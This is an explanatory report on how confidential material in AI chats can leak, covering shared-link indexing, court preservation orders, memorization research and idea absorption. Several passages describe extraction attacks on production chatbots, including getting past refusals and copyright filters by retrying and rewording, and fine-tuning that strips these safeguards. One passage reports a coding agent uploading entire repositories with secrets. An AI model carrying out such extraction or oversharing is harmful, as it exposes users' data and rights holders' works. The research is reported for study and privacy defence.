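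These results apply more to cheap or open models reached through a chain of companies than to ChatGPT or Claude used directly. Every company in the chain can see the whole prompt and answer. Anoni.net reports that Dragos considers going directly to the service provider the smallest exposure available. Users can easily misjudge the chain. On OpenRouter, for example, turning off training avoids companies that train on prompts, but not companies that store them.

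### Chats that users or their agents sent out

Most chatbots let users share a conversation with a colleague through a public link. In July 2026, Claude users found that Google had indexed some of these pages. *Privacy Nightmare* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a search restricted to Claude's sharing address returned hundreds of conversations, including legal strategy from attorneys and code from software engineers. The pages lacked the tag that tells search engines not to list them, so Google could index a link once someone had posted it publicly. Nolan took this account from a security news site that relied on a Reddit thread, so the number is rough.

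In 2025, search engines indexed shared ChatGPT and Grok chats, and Meta AI showed users' conversations in a public feed. Users had pressed a button to share these chats, so in one sense nobody broke in. But sending a link to one co-author is very different from publishing a chat to everyone who searches for its topic. An expert's chat is especially easy to find through search because few other pages contain the same technical terms.

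Coding agents can upload far more than the user meant to share. ThreatCluster reports that Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, uploaded developers' entire code repositories, including passwords and access keys, to a cloud storage bucket. A repository usually holds a project's history as well as its current code, so an engineer who asked for help with one function could also have shared the project's abandoned designs.

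### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In 2025 they won an order requiring OpenAI to keep users' chats, including deleted ones, in case they contained evidence. According to OpenAI, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero data retention, but not Enterprise or Edu accounts. A professor who had deleted a chat from her own Pro account could no longer assume it would be gone in 30 days, while a colleague's chats on the university's Edu account were unaffected.

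The court's preservation order did not affect customers with zero retention either, because OpenAI had stored nothing for the court to preserve. Their contract term gave them protection that a deletion button could not. The same term failed in the Dragos breaches because thieves copied the prompts in transit.

OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the preserved data, and only to meet legal obligations. The order didn't change anyone's training settings. Users lost control over these chats, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that an outsider read them while the order was in force.

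Judge Ona Wang ended OpenAI's general obligation to preserve ChatGPT data in an order of 9 October 2025, though OpenAI says the change took effect on 26 September. Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that logs already saved would remain accessible and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the newspaper had flagged. OpenAI later said it was still storing limited data from April to September 2025, but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

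The parties then fought over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a de-identified version in November 2025, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision in January 2026. This went further than preservation because it let the other side's lawyers and experts examine the ChatGPT conversations of people who had no part in the lawsuit. Any unpublished argument in the sample would still be readable after de-identification.

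### Why a leak through training would be harder to notice

No one has traced confidential material in any of these cases to what a model learned in training. The last column of the table shows another feature the routes share.

| Route | Example | Who could see the material | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting | Samsung, 2023 | The provider | The employer found out what staff had pasted |
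| Fault in the service | ChatGPT, 2023 | Other users active at the time | Strangers' chat titles appeared on screen |
| Open storage | DeepSeek, 2025; 302.ai, 2026 | Anyone who found the address | Security researchers found it |
| Failed access rule | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026 | Copilot, on behalf of authorized users | Customers reported it |
| Theft | Three hosting companies, 2026 | The attackers | The attackers used planted keys |
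| Public links | Claude, 2026 | Anyone who searched | Users searched for the pages |
| Court order | OpenAI, 2025 | A small OpenAI team | The court's order was public |

In each of these leaks, an employer, a user or a researcher could recognise something, but a leak through training might leave nothing to recognise. Suppose a provider trains on the mathematician's lemma and releases the new model eight months later. A stranger working on a related problem asks the model for an approach, and it suggests the condition that makes her lemma work. He has no reason to think the suggestion came from anyone in particular, and she never sees his chat. The provider could in principle compare the two conversations, but it may have cut the link between her name and the text before training.

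If she did see his answer, she would have the same difficulty as the Amazon lawyer in telling where the model got the idea. The model might have learned it from her, from somebody else's chat or from a paper she had missed, or it might have worked it out. Moore's method wouldn't help her, because his planted keys revealed a theft when someone tried to use them on a system he controlled, and a lemma can't be used to log in to a system.

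How much can be inferred from the absence of known cases depends on how likely a leak is to be noticed. If d is the chance that someone notices and documents any one leak through training, and these chances are independent, the probability that n leaks all stay hidden is (1 − d)ⁿ. If d were 1%, a hundred leaks would all stay hidden about 37% of the time, while a thousand would all stay hidden less than once in 20,000 times. For open databases, which researchers look for, d might be 50%, and ten of them would then almost certainly produce a documented case.

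Nobody knows the real value of d, and it must depend on what leaks. If a model recited a page of Samsung's source code, including internal file names, it would probably attract attention if enough people saw it, but a model that suggested a good lemma would not. The lack of known cases is therefore fair evidence that chatbots don't often recite corporate secrets word for word, but it is weak evidence against rare leaks, and even weaker evidence against ideas being repeated in different words. To find out what a model has memorized, researchers try to make it reproduce its training text.

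## How much text can be recovered from a trained model?

Researchers have recovered almost entire novels from commercial chatbots. They did best with famous novels, whose text appears many times in training data, and most of their other attempts recovered much less. A chat that enters training once is more like an obscure book than a famous one, so a model is unlikely to reproduce it word for word, though there are exceptions. Because outside researchers don't have users' chats to compare with a model's output, most of the evidence comes from published text, random strings planted in training data, and open models whose developers have released their training data.

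### Memorization, extraction and exposure

A model has memorized a piece of training text if someone could reconstruct that text from the model by any means. Extraction is the attempt to reconstruct it by querying the model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two because a model may have memorized text that nobody has found the right query for. Extraction experiments therefore give a lower bound on memorization.

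The standard test gives a model 50 tokens of known training text and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50 tokens, or about 38 words. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token passage p followed by s, and the model produces s when it starts from p and always picks the most probable next token.

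Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so Cooper and colleagues instead calculate the probability of the whole continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Ordinary prose is rarely that predictable unless the model has memorized it.

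For secrets with a fixed format, such as card numbers, there is a finer measure called exposure. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted random strings called canaries in training data, trained a model on it, and compared the model's probability for each canary with its probabilities for all the other strings that could have filled the same slot. If R is the set of possible secrets, and the rank is the true secret's position when they are in order from most to least probable, then

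exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

One canary was the sentence "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so log₂ |R| is about 30. The model gave the planted number a higher probability than any other, so its rank was 1. Since log₂ 1 is 0, the exposure was about 30 bits, the highest possible value. If the number had ranked 1,000th, the exposure would have been about 20 bits, and an attacker guessing in rank order would have needed a thousand guesses. An unplanted number typically has an exposure of about 1 bit because it ranks near the middle.

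A model may not output a secret when prompted, even if the secret has maximum exposure. In this test, the planted number began with 2, but the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so always choosing the most probable next digit would have produced the wrong number.

Exposure can't be calculated for a lemma, because nobody can list the billion other lemmas that could have taken its place. But it shows how a training process handles rare text. The most relevant test for chats involved Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on millions of users' emails. Carlini and colleagues inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times and trained the model on about a billion word sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure. Even 10,000 insertions produced an exposure of only 10, which means the model gave the canary about 1,000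 times the probability of a random alternative but was still far from producing it.

Small training sets gave very different results. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs completely memorized a canary after four insertions. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies exposure to models that predict people's movements, and says the measure has since influenced how companies audit their production systems.

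### What the early extraction experiments found

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. These included phone numbers, chat-room conversations and long random identifiers. Some came from only one training document, although a single document may repeat the same string many times.

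In a 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues measured what makes extraction easier, using GPT-Neo, a family of open models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. When model size increased tenfold, the share of test passages reproduced word for word rose by 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. The models rarely reproduced strings that occurred only a few times in the training data, but the chance rose steeply with repetition.

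The researchers deliberately chose a sample with a lot of repeated text, so these percentages are much higher than they would be for typical training data. They also checked that larger models weren't just better at guessing. GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) then attacked a commercial chatbot, ChatGPT, and recovered over 10,000 unique training examples for about $200. They found personal information about dozens of people, bibliographic data from hundreds of research papers, and the full abstract of a paper in a Nature publication. Their attack disrupted the conversational behaviour ChatGPT had learned in later training. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024),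 a thesis that describes the work, this made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times more often than usual.

### How much room a model has

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can memorize in total. They trained small GPT-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random token sequences. A random sequence has no pattern to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting it by memorizing it. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits of information.

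As the researchers added more sequences, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling each parameter's numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra space didn't hold extra text.

Ordinary text is harder to study because a model can also complete it through general skill, just as it can finish a sum it has never seen. Morris and colleagues therefore compared each trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If the reference model needs 120 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs only 90, the trained model has memorized 30 bits of that sentence. The researchers found that once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less of each text and learned more general patterns. With enough data and no duplicates, models reproduced passages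 from the training set no more often than passages they had never seen, so the remaining successes came from general skill.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the mathematician's lemma. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. If that capacity were divided evenly across the training text, a 3,000-token chat would get about 6 bits, which is less than it takes to record one random token in their experiment.

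This estimate extrapolates far from results on small models, and a larger commercial model would have more capacity. It also assumes that models divide their capacity evenly among texts, which they don't.

### Famous books and obscure ones

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50. Many of the books were in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which included Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books.

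On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages sampled from that collection. But it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and could reproduce *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from the first few words. About 91% of the Harry Potter book lay in passages that the model would produce at least once in a hundred attempts, compared with 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. In a novel published in 2025, after the model's training, the method found only the copyright notice and popular quotations, so lucky guesses don't explain the results for the other books.

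A low average therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular text is safe. Repetition probably explains much of the difference between the two novels, since websites quote *Harry Potter* so often, but Cooper and colleagues say that it is not fully understood why models memorize some texts. An unpublished lemma has even fewer copies than *Sandman Slim*.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but these haven't always worked. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four of these models the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. The other two refused at first, and getting past the refusals for *Harry Potter* took 258 attempts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. The researchers counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.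 The table shows their best-known result, from one run per model in August or September 2025.

| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking of how much the models memorize. *Harry Potter* also isn't typical. The researchers tried 13 books, most of them chosen because Llama had memorized them well. Most of their attempts on the 11 still in copyright recovered 10% or less of the book. They recovered much more from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, getting over 94% of four books and at least 32% of three others. The first step failed on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel,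 and for a book published after the models were trained.

### What models retain from later training

Most of this evidence concerns pre-training, where any one chat would be a tiny part of the data. Chats can also be used in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, where the data sets are much smaller. OLMo 2, an open model, was trained on 22.4 terabytes of text in pre-training but on only 939,000 examples in its first round of fine-tuning. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that models tend to memorize data from late in training. The estimate of 6 bits per chat may therefore be far too low for a chat in a fine-tuning set.

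Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that models do reproduce data from these later stages. They generated a million samples from OLMo 2 and searched the fine-tuning data for the closest match to each. To compare meaning as well as spelling, they used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced an arithmetic problem and its worked solution but changed the wrong answers in the multiple-choice list. A character-by-character comparison gave the output a similarity of 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorization, while the embedding model gave it 0.99. The researchers estimate that character matching missed at least nine out of ten such cases. Low rates of word-for-word recall are therefore limited reassurance, because a lemma with its variables renamed would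 be just as useful to a rival.

The same study also gives some reason for reassurance. Its method was more likely to recover examples when the training data contained similar ones, such as other versions of the same puzzle. A new idea has few similar examples, so the most original part of a chat may be the hardest to recover. The method also requires control over hidden formatting that users of commercial chatbots don't have, so it doesn't directly apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

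Preference training seems to leave fewer traces of the original text. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) notes that memorization could occur in the initial fine-tuning, in the scoring model that learns people's preferences, or in the reinforcement learning that follows. The survey describes a 2024 finding that text memorized in fine-tuning usually remained after the other two stages, but that there was minimal evidence that models memorized the data used in those two stages. This is plausible because the chatbot learns from the scores and doesn't have to predict the text of the comparisons.

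Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is more troubling. Barbero and colleagues extracted exact training questions from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained this way on public data. Training had raised the model's probability of generating some questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The result surprised them because this training rewards good answers and doesn't directly teach a model to write the questions. If a provider turned the mathematician's lemma into a task, her statement of the lemma would be the part most at risk of extraction.

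Models can also memorize text they generate during reinforcement learning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that models memorized their own false answers and generally kept them as training continued. A common penalty for drifting too far from the original model reduced the effect by only 0.52 points on average.

### Why an expert's chat rarely comes back, and when it might

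Suppose that the mathematician's chat enters pre-training once and raises the average probability the model gives each token of her argument from 50% to 55%. The probability of a particular 50-token passage would rise more than a hundredfold, from about one in a quadrillion (0.5⁵⁰), but would still be only about one in ten trillion. The percentages are invented, but they show how training can have a real effect on a model without making it reproduce the text. In the standard test, an attacker would also need to know the beginning of the passage.

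In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of rarity by inserting book passages, biographies and dialogues up to 256 times into training sets of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Models memorized a text less well when the same number of copies was spread through the larger set, and they could forget text that appeared only early in training. Commercial models are trained on still more text. Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times as many as the larger set.

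Repeated drafts weaken this protection. If the mathematician pastes her whole paper into a new chat after every revision, she may leave forty near-copies of the same proof in a year. Developers remove duplicates, but small edits make the copies harder to match. Forty copies would be a lot in a fine-tuning set of under a million examples, though judging by Smart Compose, they would still be very few in pre-training.

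A coding agent can send the same text to the model many times without the user noticing. At each step it usually sends the whole session so far, including any files it has read, so a hundred-step session can send the same file a hundred times. Whether the training set then contains one copy of the file or a hundred depends on how the provider stores the session and removes duplicates.

The risk is greatest when someone fine-tunes a model on a small specialised dataset, such as a laboratory's reports or a company's support conversations. The model may go through the data several times and has ample capacity to store it. Many developers fine-tune by training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter for adapters on one model and treats its capacity estimates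 as lower bounds. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could store 20 million bits, enough for about 1.8 million random tokens at 11 bits each. Ordinary prose takes up less space because it is more predictable.

It may also be possible to recover what a user wanted, even if none of the user's sentences can be recovered. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant bot fine-tuned on conversations. Given only that a customer wants somewhere expensive, the bot fills in the rest of a request from its training data, which was for Chinese food in the north of town. For a laboratory, the equivalent might be the material, temperature and pressure of an unpublished experiment.

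### What filters hide

If a chatbot won't recite a text, either the model hasn't memorized it or a safeguard has stopped it. Providers train their models to refuse such requests, and some also run separate programs that block output matching protected works. An outsider who sees only the refusal can't tell which explanation is right.

Ahmed and colleagues encountered both kinds of safeguard. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to Google's explanation of its copyright filter, until they changed their settings and wording. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. They recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried refused requests, since the model sometimes complied with a request it had previously refused.

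Fine-tuning can remove much of this protection. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained three commercial-scale models, including GPT-4o, to turn plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of other books, without supplying the opening words of any passage. Before this training, GPT-4o never produced more than 26 consecutive words from any of the 81 test books. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single passages of over 460 words. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors.

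The 85–90% figure needs careful interpretation because it includes matches as short as five words. When the researchers trained on one author and tested on others, 77% of the matching text was in runs of five to nine words, and only 6% was in runs of 50 or more. But GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in these longer runs, which chance can't explain. The researchers also compared Llama 3.1 405B before and after it was trained to act as a chatbot. The earlier version readily reproduced the books, while the later one hardly did until fine-tuning restored most of the text.

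For some famous books, these results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from".

Later training can also bring out memorized text by accident. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained models on facts that contained no personal information. The models then became better at reciting email addresses they had memorized earlier. For DeepSeek-V3.1, recall rose from 0.155 to 0.370. A provider that tests a model for leaks before release would therefore need to test it again after each new round of training.

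These methods can recover only text that the model has memorized, so they don't make it any more likely that the model memorized the mathematician's lemma. But if it did, a copyright filter won't protect the lemma. The filter needs something to compare the output with, and one designed for published books has no copy of her chat. To protect chats in the same way, a provider would have to keep them, or at least digital fingerprints of them, after users had asked for their deletion.

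A filter that compares wording would also miss paraphrases. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, models that stopped reproducing a book word for word often kept using its characters, themes and plot in new sentences.

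## Can a model learn an idea from a conversation without repeating its words?

Yes, models can learn a fact from training text and use it in sentences that appear nowhere in that text. But in experiments this took many exposures or very concentrated training, and the researchers tested invented facts, not research methods. A provider could also gain an idea from users' corrections, from training tasks built on their problems, or from statistics about what they discuss, but there is much less evidence about these routes.

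Whether a model can learn an expert user's ideas matters more to her than whether it can recite her chats. A rival who learns which condition makes the mathematician's lemma work can write his own proof without copying a sentence. De-identification removes her name but not that condition, and a filter that also removed ideas would remove most of what makes an expert's chats worth training on.

Cao (2025), in *Black Box Absorption*, calls the thing at risk an "idea unit", the smallest piece of new content that someone could act on. Cao defines an idea unit by what it makes possible, so the mathematician's lemma is the same idea unit in English, in symbols or in code. In black box absorption, a provider's opaque systems take in users' new ideas, generalize them and put them to other uses. Part of Cao's argument is economic. To get useful help, the mathematician has to explain her idea in enough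 detail for the chatbot to work on it, and the same explanation would be enough for someone else to work on it. The provider may also have the computing power and staff to finish the work first.

Cao traces a path from the terms of service through logging, sampling and human annotation to retraining, and suggests that the people who select training data may especially favor new and complex prompts. Cao based this path on public documents and ran no experiments. The paper presents a careful argument about what could happen to an idea, but doesn't measure how often it happens.

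### How many exposures a new fact needs

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, came closer to measuring it. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, on ordinary data with 120 invented passages added, including one about the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. Each passage appeared either once or ten times, with repeats 100 training steps apart. Each step covered a batch of 2,048 text sequences.

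The researchers then checked how much probability the model gave to the correct endings of test sentences. Some sentences were copied from a passage, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several of its statements. The last kind is the most similar of the three to using a lemma in a proof.

Every exposure immediately raised the probability of the correct endings, and the gain then faded. Gains were largest for the original sentences and smallest for the combinations. Between t₁ and t₂ steps after the peak, the model lost a share of its gain equal to about a · log(t₂/t₁), where a is a constant that measures the speed of forgetting. It therefore lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

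Rewording the passage each time hardly reduced what the model learned. Exact copies produced larger gains at first, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the remaining gains were similar. Explaining an idea in new words in every chat therefore gives an expert little protection.

Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold". If the gap between exposures is so long that each gain disappears before the next exposure, the gains never add up, however long training lasts. They expect the threshold to vary with the kind of fact and with how many related facts are in the data.

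Storing facts reliably seems to take many more than ten exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with details such as each person's birthday, university and employer. In their main experiments the wording changed almost every time, so the models had to learn the facts rather than memorize the wording. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which appears to be their limit. After 100 exposures they stored half as much.

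The models' capacity for facts they had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20 when seven of every eight training tokens came from useless text. Putting a special marker before every useful passage reduced the drop to a factor of 2, because the models learned which text was worth storing. A provider that labels training text by source or quality might get more from rare expert chats than the exposure counts suggest. These figures describe how much a model can hold when many facts share its limited capacity, so they don't set a minimum number of exposures for any single fact.

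Concentrated training can work much faster. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind inserted 1,320 unusual texts into the training of several models, one text at a time (*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, 2025). Each text filled one of the eight places in every batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also gave vermilion as a colour for sand, polluted water and human skin.

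The less a model had expected the key word beforehand, the more the word spread into other answers. The word spread very little if the model had already given it a probability above about one in a thousand. Surprising text therefore changed the models more than predictable text did, so originality may not protect an idea. But the models had picked up the word without learning where it applied. Training on a new technique might likewise change a model a lot without teaching it to reproduce the technique in a usable form.

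### One lemma in forty sessions

Suppose the mathematician states her key lemma in 40 sessions over six months, in slightly different words each time, with training switched on. If the provider uses all 40 sessions in one training run, the model gets 40 exposures to the lemma. Chang and colleagues used 10 exposures in their experiment, Sun and colleagues used up to 40, and Allen-Zhu and Li used 100. The count alone is weak evidence of whether the model would learn the lemma, because these experiments differ enormously in how much other text came between exposures.

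In pre-training, the provider would presumably scatter her chats through the rest of the data. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, the size used for Llama 3, the lemma would appear about once every 375 billion tokens, or once in 190 million passages of about 2,000 tokens each. Chang and colleagues showed their model each invented fact about 900 times as often as that, and its gains still faded. In a fine-tuning set of 939,000 examples, like OLMo 2's, the lemma would appear about once in 23,500 examples.

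| Setting | Exposures | How often the material came up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 10 | Once in about 205,000 passages | Small gains that added up, then faded |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 100 | Depended on the number of facts | Half of full capacity |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 1,000 | Depended on the number of facts | Full capacity |
| Sun and colleagues | 20–40 | Once in 8 examples | Learned, and spread into other answers |
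| Forty sessions in pre-training | Up to 40 | Once in about 190 million passages | Untested, probably very little |
| Forty sessions in fine-tuning | Up to 40 | Once in about 23,500 examples | Untested, possibly much more |

Pre-training on the 40 sessions would therefore probably not teach a model the lemma well enough for the model to state it to a stranger who hadn't mentioned it. Fine-tuning on them might, because the lemma would come up nearly nine times as often as the facts in Chang and colleagues' experiment. But they also found that models forget faster when trained in smaller batches, which are common in fine-tuning.

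The provider may also use far fewer than 40 sessions. It might select only four of them, or its cut-off date might fall halfway through the six months. The chatbot adds more copies of the lemma by restating it in its replies, but copies within one chat mostly affect the same few weight adjustments.

It is harder to know whether results about facts apply to methods. Unlike a birthday, which is arbitrary, a lemma has logical connections to things the model already knows. Those connections might make the lemma easier to learn, but they might also mean that the model has to learn much more than a single sentence before it can use it. The effect of model size is also uncertain. Chang and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion. Wei and colleagues used models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters so that academic groups could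 afford to work with them. The largest commercial models may learn more from a single chat than any of these models did.

Even a faint trace could matter if the provider uses the model for research. Suppose the model proposes the lemma's key condition once in a million attempts at the larger problem, and training on her chats raises this to once in 10,000. Another user who asks once will almost certainly not see the condition. But suppose the provider runs 10,000 attempts and checks them automatically. If p is the chance of success per attempt, the chance of finding the condition at least once is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. With these invented numbers, training on her chats raises that chance from about 1% to 63%.

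### Corrections and training tasks

The mathematician's corrections could pass on her judgement about what to try. Suppose the chatbot proposes four approaches to her problem, and she rejects three and tells it to pursue the fourth. If the provider trains on her preference, later models become slightly more likely to choose the fourth approach on similar problems, even if the training data doesn't include her proof.

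Researchers have found little sign that models memorize the text used in preference training. But this training is meant to change which answers a model chooses, and a test for memorized text wouldn't detect that change. One specialist's corrections would be a tiny part of the data, so their effect is probably small, but nobody appears to have measured it. The effect could be larger if a human annotator rewrites the chatbot's reply to include her correction, which is one of the steps Cao describes. A model would then learn to imitate text that contains the correction.

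A provider needs only one session to turn her lemma into a training task. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task many times, so one session can lead to many exposures to the lemma. If a proof checker accepts one of the attempts, the provider has a proof in its training records before it releases the new model. The provider might not notice, because training can continue without anyone reading the successful attempts.

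There is some evidence that a provider has based tasks on users' requests. *Clio*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that groups of real requests informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks Anthropic used to study what kinds of work the model prefers. Because these were test tasks and drew on groups of requests, they don't show that anyone's unpublished problem became training material.

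### What a provider could learn from grouping conversations

The groups came from Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, a system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A small Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and summarizes the user's request in at most two sentences, leaving out proper nouns and personal details. Clio then uses an embedding model to group similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that contains private information.

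The researchers tested these steps on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The analyst sees only the groups and details such as their size and how fast they are growing.

Suppose the minimum is 50 accounts and a dozen people work on the mathematician's problem. They could have 600 conversations about it in a month and still fall short. Clio would either discard their group or merge it into a larger one, perhaps on proofs about differential equations, and describe what most chats in the larger group have in common. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't identify rare patterns, even very important ones, but this limitation also protects people in a tiny field.

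A famous problem gets less protection, because Clio counts all accounts, not only those of specialists. If 500 students and amateurs also ask about the problem, the group passes the minimum and analysts can see it, although the group's description probably wouldn't mention the specialists' method.

Clio's final check also does little to protect ideas, because it rates each description by how easily someone could identify a person, small group or organization from it. A description of a new proof technique, without names, could receive the best possible score. An outside audit described in Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) showed that distinctive content can survive the process. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London couldn't identify any users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description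 contained phrases unique to that project. Anthropic thinks a private tool is very unlikely to be revealed this way, since many unrelated users would have to share it, and it plans to raise the minimums substantially. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz argue that such layers of protection are not enough without a formal mathematical guarantee.

A provider can also change the minimums. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic can also have Clio select conversations on a single topic before grouping them, as it did for the 2024 US elections. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

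A provider without Anthropic's restrictions could therefore cheaply select the chats about one area of mathematics and have a model judge how close each user seemed to a proof. The company could then decide where to use its computing time, even if no later model trained on the chats. There is no public evidence that any provider has done this. The threat model in Anthropic's appendix wouldn't settle the question, because it covers the data Anthropic shares with outside researchers and excludes its internal use of the tool.

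### Cao's remedies

Cao proposes three principles to protect users' ideas. Control would let the mathematician decide, for each idea, whether the provider may store it, show it to reviewers or train on it, and would let her demand its removal if the provider ignored her choice. Under traceability, every copy of the idea would carry a record of where it came from and how the provider used it. Equitability would give her credit, payment or some other benefit if an idea she had agreed to share improved a product.

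These are reasonable aims, but traceability conflicts with de-identification, because a record of origin has to keep some link between a chat and its author. The provider would also need software that recognises the same idea in different words, and Cao doesn't show how to build it.

Tracing an idea through a trained model is harder still. Data attribution methods estimate how a model's output would have differed without a particular piece of training data. The most direct test is to retrain the model without it, but that takes far too much computation to do for every chat, so researchers use approximations. If the training data contains 40 versions of the same lemma, removing one might change almost nothing because the other 39 remain. The provider would have to find all 40 and estimate their combined effect.

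### Why resemblance is weak evidence

Without such tracing, an expert's only evidence is usually the resemblance between her idea and a model's answer. But AI models can now solve research problems that specialists had left open, and much of what they need is in the public literature. The mathematician built her lemma partly from published results, and a model trained on the same papers could combine them in the same way. People also make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. The chatbot may also have suggested part of the lemma to her, in which case the model could produce that part before training on her chats.

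Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. If C means that the model learned the lemma from her chats, and R means that it produces something closely resembling the lemma, then

odds of C after seeing R = odds of C before × P(R | C) / P(R | not C)

Suppose she starts with a 1% suspicion that the provider captured her idea, and that a model that had learned the lemma would produce it half the time. If a model not trained on her chats would produce it once in a thousand tries, the resemblance raises her suspicion to about 83%. If a stronger model would find the lemma from the literature 20% of the time, the same resemblance raises it to only about 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why resemblance becomes weaker evidence as models improve. The Week's *Proof* (2026) covers two mathematicians' complaint that OpenAI used their unpublished work, and the same caution applies there.

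Other people working on the problem might well find the same correct and useful lemma, so the model could have learned it from the public literature. That source would be much less likely if the model also repeated an unnecessary assumption from her third draft or a term she had made up.

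## Did AI companies use scientists' unpublished work in the disputes of 2026?

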